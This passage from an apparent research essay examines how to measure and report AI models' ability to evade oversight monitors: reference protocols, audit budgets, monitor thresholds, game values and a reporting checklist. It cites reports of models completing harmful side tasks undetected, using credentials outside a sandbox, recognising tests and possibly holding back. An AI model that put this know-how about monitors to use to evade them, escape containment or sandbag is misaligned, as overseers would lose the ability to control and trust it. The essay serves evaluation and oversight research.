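| Model one unit below | 27% | 73% |

The first model remains unlikely to succeed, although its chance has risen sevenfold, which could matter if a single success would be disastrous. The second goes from probable failure to probable success. To judge the first model, an evaluator needs to know only that oversight meets some minimum standard, though that standard must be defined carefully when monitors have no fixed ranking. To judge the second, the evaluator needs to know much more about the monitor, the audit budget and the response to an alarm.

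Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model moved closer to the pass mark for awareness. It succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the other awareness challenges were uneven, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. DeepMind therefore placed it below the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

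If a later model passes the awareness tests, the inability argument will rest on stealth alone, a skill that DeepMind measures with simulated oversight and judges against an assumed standard of real oversight. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to improve many of the abilities involved, since planning, creativity and an understanding of the deployment setting make a model more useful. They want a safety case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

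Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published the month after the tracked level came into force, gives no result for that level. DeepMind judged the model unlikely to reach any critical level because its relevant capabilities had not materially increased over Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the old first level, which is some evidence about the tracked level too because the two levels are worded similarly. But the card does not give Gemini 3.5 Flash's own stealth and awareness scores or describe the oversight the model would face, so readers cannot judge how much weaker that oversight could become before DeepMind's conclusion no longer held.

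## Scores that state the protocol

A developer that describes the oversight can report the evasion rate under one reference protocol, a table of rates across monitors and audit budgets, the smallest audit budget that keeps evasion below a chosen level, or the game value within stated limits. All of these are compatible with the weak claim, but they suit different decisions.

### One reference protocol

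A reference protocol is one that evaluators agree to use for every model so they can compare the results. Anthropic does something similar within its own reports. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes 24 tasks that each pair ordinary work with a harmful side task. Anthropic had upgraded the monitor to Claude Opus 4.8, with the instructions it uses to monitor its own internal traffic, and also ran earlier models against the new monitor. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 16–17% of attempts, about the same as the earlier Mythos Preview.

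Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview had come out in April, and *Covert Capabilities*, which summarizes the card's findings, gives the model's rate at that time as about 4–5%. Under the same protocol, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 are about equally good at evasion, but anyone who compared April's figure for the first with September's for the second would conclude that the newer model was more than three times as good. A larger sample would not fix this mistake, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the standard one by three-year survival.

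Mythos Preview's rate probably rose because of a change on the red team's side. Anthropic had changed the monitor, but it had also run an automated search for the instructions that produced the most undetected successes. In another test in the September card, the same kind of search markedly raised the rates of every model except Claude Sonnet 5. The monitor stayed fixed during the search, so the result measures how well an attacker with optimized instructions does against a monitor that cannot adapt.

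Anthropic reported the highest-scoring run for each model and condition, which can inflate a rate by chance. Suppose five sets of instructions each have a true evasion rate of 15% and are each tried 100 times. The best of the five will score about 19% on average. Running the best-scoring instructions again on fresh attempts would remove this error. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate in its description of the test, so a reader cannot work out how many audits a company would need to match the result.

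A reference rate requires a monitor that every tester can run for years, along with working copies of older models. It is useful for tracking whether evasion ability is rising. A company with a different monitor or fewer auditors could be badly misled if it took the reference rate as a measure of its own risk.

### A table across monitors and budgets

That company would learn more from a table that included a protocol like its own. The September card includes a small part of such a table. Mythos 5.1's rate rose from 16–17% to about 25% when the monitor could not read the reasoning. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that has no access to a model's reasoning.

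A full table takes much more work. Testing three models against five monitors, with 200 attempts in each combination, requires 3,000 attempts. Adding audit budgets adds little work, because testers can store the suspicion scores and apply any threshold afterwards. This works only if the red team would have made the same attempts at every budget. A red team that knows the defence can audit only 1% of outputs may take risks that it would avoid at 20%, in which case testers have to run separate attempts for each budget.

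The number of tries also belongs in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers highly variable. They used no special method of attack, yet 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that the requests came from had reported a 31% success rate with one try each, though it used a different setting and judge. In an evasion test, a failed try may also raise an alarm, so the table has to state whether the model can continue after an alarm.

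If a table has 15 independent entries, each with a 95% confidence interval, there is a 54% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A developer can also choose which monitors to include, and a reader can pick out the most convenient entry. Tables are therefore most useful when the testers choose the monitors and budgets before seeing any results.

### The smallest sufficient audit budget

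Instead of fixing the budget and measuring evasion, testers can fix the acceptable level of evasion and find the smallest budget that achieves it. This expresses the result as a cost to the defender. Take the earlier normal scores with a spread of 1, and let μ be the mean score of the attacks. To keep the unflagged share of attacks at m, the defence needs:

threshold = μ + Φ⁻¹(m)

share of honest outputs flagged = 1 − Φ(threshold)

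Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. If attacks have a mean of 2, holding the unflagged share to 10% requires a threshold of 0.72, which flags 24% of honest outputs. If they have a mean of 3, the threshold can be 1.72, which flags only 4%. The requirement grows quickly as the target gets stricter:

| Unflagged share of attacks allowed | Honest outputs flagged, attacks with mean 2 | Honest outputs flagged, attacks with mean 3 |
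|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 24% | 4% |
| 5% | 36% | 9% |
| 1% | 63% | 25% |

When attacks are rare, these percentages are also roughly the audit budgets. A company with 10,000 outputs a day, each taking 15 minutes to review, would need about 74 full-time auditors to reach the 10% target for the first model and 14 for the second. Scores in this form suit a company deciding whether it can afford to oversee a model properly. It might be willing to pay for 14 auditors but not 74, and it would be hard to make that decision from a single evasion rate.

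The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise 95%, the monitor has to flag more of the attacks, and the budget for the first model rises from 24% to 35%. If they recognise only 80%, no budget can bring evasion down to 10%, because a fifth of the attacks would get through even if the company audited everything.

The required budget still depends on the monitor. A better monitor that raised the mean score of the first model's attacks from 2 to 3 would cut the required budget from 24% to 4% without any change in the model. The ranking can also depend on the target for the unflagged share. Of the two models that changed places earlier, model A needs a 20% budget and model B a 47% budget to hold that share to 10%. If the target is 50%, model A needs 7% and model B only 2%. A developer could therefore make either model look easier to oversee by choosing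 the target, just as they could by choosing the budget.

### Measuring resistance by the dose

Microbiologists have long measured a bacterium's resistance to a drug by the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration of the drug that prevents visible growth under defined laboratory conditions within a defined time. A strain with an MIC of 8 milligrams per litre is harder to stop than one with an MIC of 1, much as a model that requires a 24% audit budget is harder to oversee than one that requires 4%.

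The test conditions are part of the definition of the MIC. ISO's *Susceptibility testing of infectious agents* (2019), the international standard for one way of measuring it, specifies the broth, the volume and the number of bacteria, because changing that number alone can change the result. *Broth microdilution reference methodology* (Matuschek, 2022) states that "Results change with changed parameters." Laboratories also test reference strains with known, stable properties to detect problems with the procedure. Evasion testers could similarly keep an old model whose results against the reference monitor they know.

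Laboratories test concentrations that double at each step, and ISO says that results generally span two to three steps. If evasion testers used budgets of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, the two models in the example would require budgets of 32% and 8%. For the second model, a 4% budget just misses the 10% target. Such a coarse scale would discourage readers from taking small differences seriously.

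The comparison fails because a model, unlike a bacterium in the standard broth, may recognise the reference protocol and behave differently under it. Its developer may also train it, deliberately or not, in ways that change its score only there. A bacterial strain that evolves to survive a higher dose in the broth has become harder to stop under those conditions, but a model with a lower evasion rate on a familiar test may be just as able to evade an unfamiliar monitor.

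### The game value within stated limits

The game value accounts for adaptation by assuming that both sides play as well as they can. Estimating it requires agreement on the budget, the available monitors and what each side may know, then a long search by both teams. The value is useful to a company choosing a defence against a model that may know its audit plan. But it assumes that the company uses the best plan available, and a worse plan could lead to a higher evasion rate.

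Testers can approximate the value by running every attack they have found against every audit plan they have built, then solving the resulting table as a game. Ten attacks and six plans, with 200 runs per pair, would require 12,000 runs. The answer holds only for those attacks and plans, so readers need to know how long each team searched and when it last improved its result.

Cryptographers also care about the best possible attack. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000; full version of work presented in 1997) expresses an attacker's success as an explicit function of its resources, including computing time, the number of messages it can have encrypted, and the amount of encrypted text it sees. The paper keeps these resources separate because genuine pairs of original and encrypted text are usually harder to obtain than computing time.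 An encryption scheme's "advantage function" is the greatest advantage over guessing that any attacker can achieve within given limits on these resources.

One of their results concerns cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting a long message in blocks. For n blocks of 64 bits, the attacker's advantage is at most:

2ε + (n² − n)/2⁶⁴

Here ε is the greatest advantage an attacker with corresponding resources can have against the underlying cipher. The second term is about 1 in 17 million after 8.4 megabytes of data and 1 in 16 after 8.6 gigabytes. Encrypting about a thousand times as much data makes this term about a million times larger, and a user can use this to decide how much data to encrypt before changing the key. An evasion report could similarly show how the evasion rate grows with the number of attempts, the red team's working time and the feedback it receives from the monitor.

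The numbers would not give the same guarantee, however. Bellare and colleagues prove a limit that covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided that the underlying cipher is sound. Evasion testers have no comparable theorem about AI monitors. Apart from sampling error, the score of their best attack is only a lower bound on the maximum, and a model that adapts to the reference protocol may exceed that score.

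Their advantage function also describes the encryption scheme, not a particular attacker. It takes the maximum over all attackers, which removes the differences that someone comparing AI models wants to measure. The closest equivalent would be a guarantee that a protocol holds against every model with certain resources. This would be very useful for deployment, but it would not rank the models.

### Deciding and comparing are different uses

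To decide whether to deploy a model, a company needs the evasion rate under the protocol it will actually run. The tests should use the company's own monitor, threshold and auditors on the kind of work the model will do. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* could not find these details in the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They knew the case concerned "internal deployment", but not which teams would use the model, what oversight would apply, or whether the phrase covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They want a safety case to state the decision it supports, the system and its environment, and how long the argument remains valid.

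*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, points out that published results can help outsiders anticipate new capabilities and give them time to prepare. For forecasting, a rate that is too high or too low in absolute terms can still be useful if the test conditions stay the same. Legal thresholds also depend on comparable scores. A law that imposed extra duties on models with an evasion rate above 20% would have no definite meaning until it specified a protocol, but it might work reasonably well with any of several protocols.

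Microbiologists keep these uses apart. ISO removed the definitions of "susceptible", "intermediate" and "resistant" from the 2019 edition of its standard, which covers only the measurement. The standard refers laboratories to expert bodies, such as the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST), for the breakpoints, the values that separate the categories. EUCAST's *Terminology relating to methods for the determination of susceptibility of bacteria* (2000) explains that "resistant" has two senses. A bacterium with a weak resistance mechanism is resistant in the microbiological sense even if ordinary treatment still works. Similarly, a new model could be measurably better at evasion under a reference protocol while a particular company's defence still catches it.

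Converting a reference rate into an estimate of real risk requires evidence. EUCAST says that clinical categories should ideally be based on how infections respond to a standard treatment, and that experts have to rely partly on consensus when they lack this information. AI companies have very few known cases of deliberate evasion to compare with test scores, so their conversion rule would depend much more on judgment. Until better evidence exists, testing the actual protocol is the safer basis for a deployment decision.

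### Whether to adopt a convention

The best argument for a convention is that it can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Laboratories that use standard broth can compare strains and check new methods against a common reference, even though the broth is not human blood. Jo and Wilson describe a similar view of AI benchmarks, that simplicity and standardisation matter most because they let researchers make progress together. They accept that such benchmarks are legitimate, but want evaluators to state their assumptions, especially when people use the results beyond their original purpose.

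A convention also commits a developer before the results arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz complains about the unstated biology limit but thinks Anthropic's judgments about thresholds are usually good. Even if they are good, a threshold on an agreed scale would let outsiders check the decision and would be harder for a company to adjust after an inconvenient result.

On the other side, Jo and Wilson set out the view that a benchmark's main purpose is to predict what happens in use. A reference protocol may predict this poorly for companies whose oversight is very different. If models change rank between protocols, the choice of reference also determines which developer's product is scored as more dangerous. Developers would then have good reason to lobby over the choice, and no statistical method could settle the dispute.

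A fixed test also gives developers something to optimise for. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. AI models could distort a test even if their developers were honest. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall may reflect better behaviour, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models did that it suspected it was in an evaluation, so better recognition of tests could explain part of the fall.

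An independent body could reduce these problems by keeping some reference monitors private and replacing them regularly, with enough overlap to link the old results to the new. That would take continuing work. Decades after microbiologists began standardising their tests, EUCAST (2026) was still consulting on a draft procedure for evaluating reference methods. Before adopting a reference protocol, evaluators should also check that several reasonable candidates rank the models in the same order.

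A convention seems worthwhile as a trigger for closer examination. A high evasion rate under the reference protocol is good evidence of ability, since a model cannot easily fake success, but a low rate is weaker evidence because the model may have held back or the monitor may happen to be good at catching that model. A law could therefore require tests under the actual protocol whenever the reference rate is high, without exempting every model whose rate is low.

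### What to publish with a score

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts on their reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Evaluators who follow it report the exact model version, the safeguards in place during testing, the number of runs and the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. These tests have no opponent, so a checklist for evasion scores also needs entries describing the defence the model faced. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving any details that could help people misuse a model to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

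At a minimum, a published evasion score should state:

- the exact model version, the software and safeguards around it, and any special training for the test
- the assigned tasks, the forbidden goals, and how the testers decided whether the model had reached them
- the monitor's version and instructions, and whether it could read the model's reasoning as well as its finished work
- the threshold, the false-positive rate it produced, the kind of honest work used to measure that rate, and whether the rate applies to single steps or whole tasks
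- the audit budget, the share of attacks in the test, how often auditors recognised an attack, and what happened after an alarm
- what the red team knew about the defence, how long it worked, how many attempts it had, and whether the blue team could respond
- how the testers combined repeated attempts into one rate
- the rate of completed acts and the rate of missed acts separately, with the number of attempts and the margin of error for each
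- the monitor's error rates for each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for automatic judges generally
- any signs that the model recognised the test or held back
- any runs left out of the report, including runs on earlier versions of the model, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends
- the decision the score is meant to support, the deployments it applies to, and the changes to the model or the defence that would require a new test
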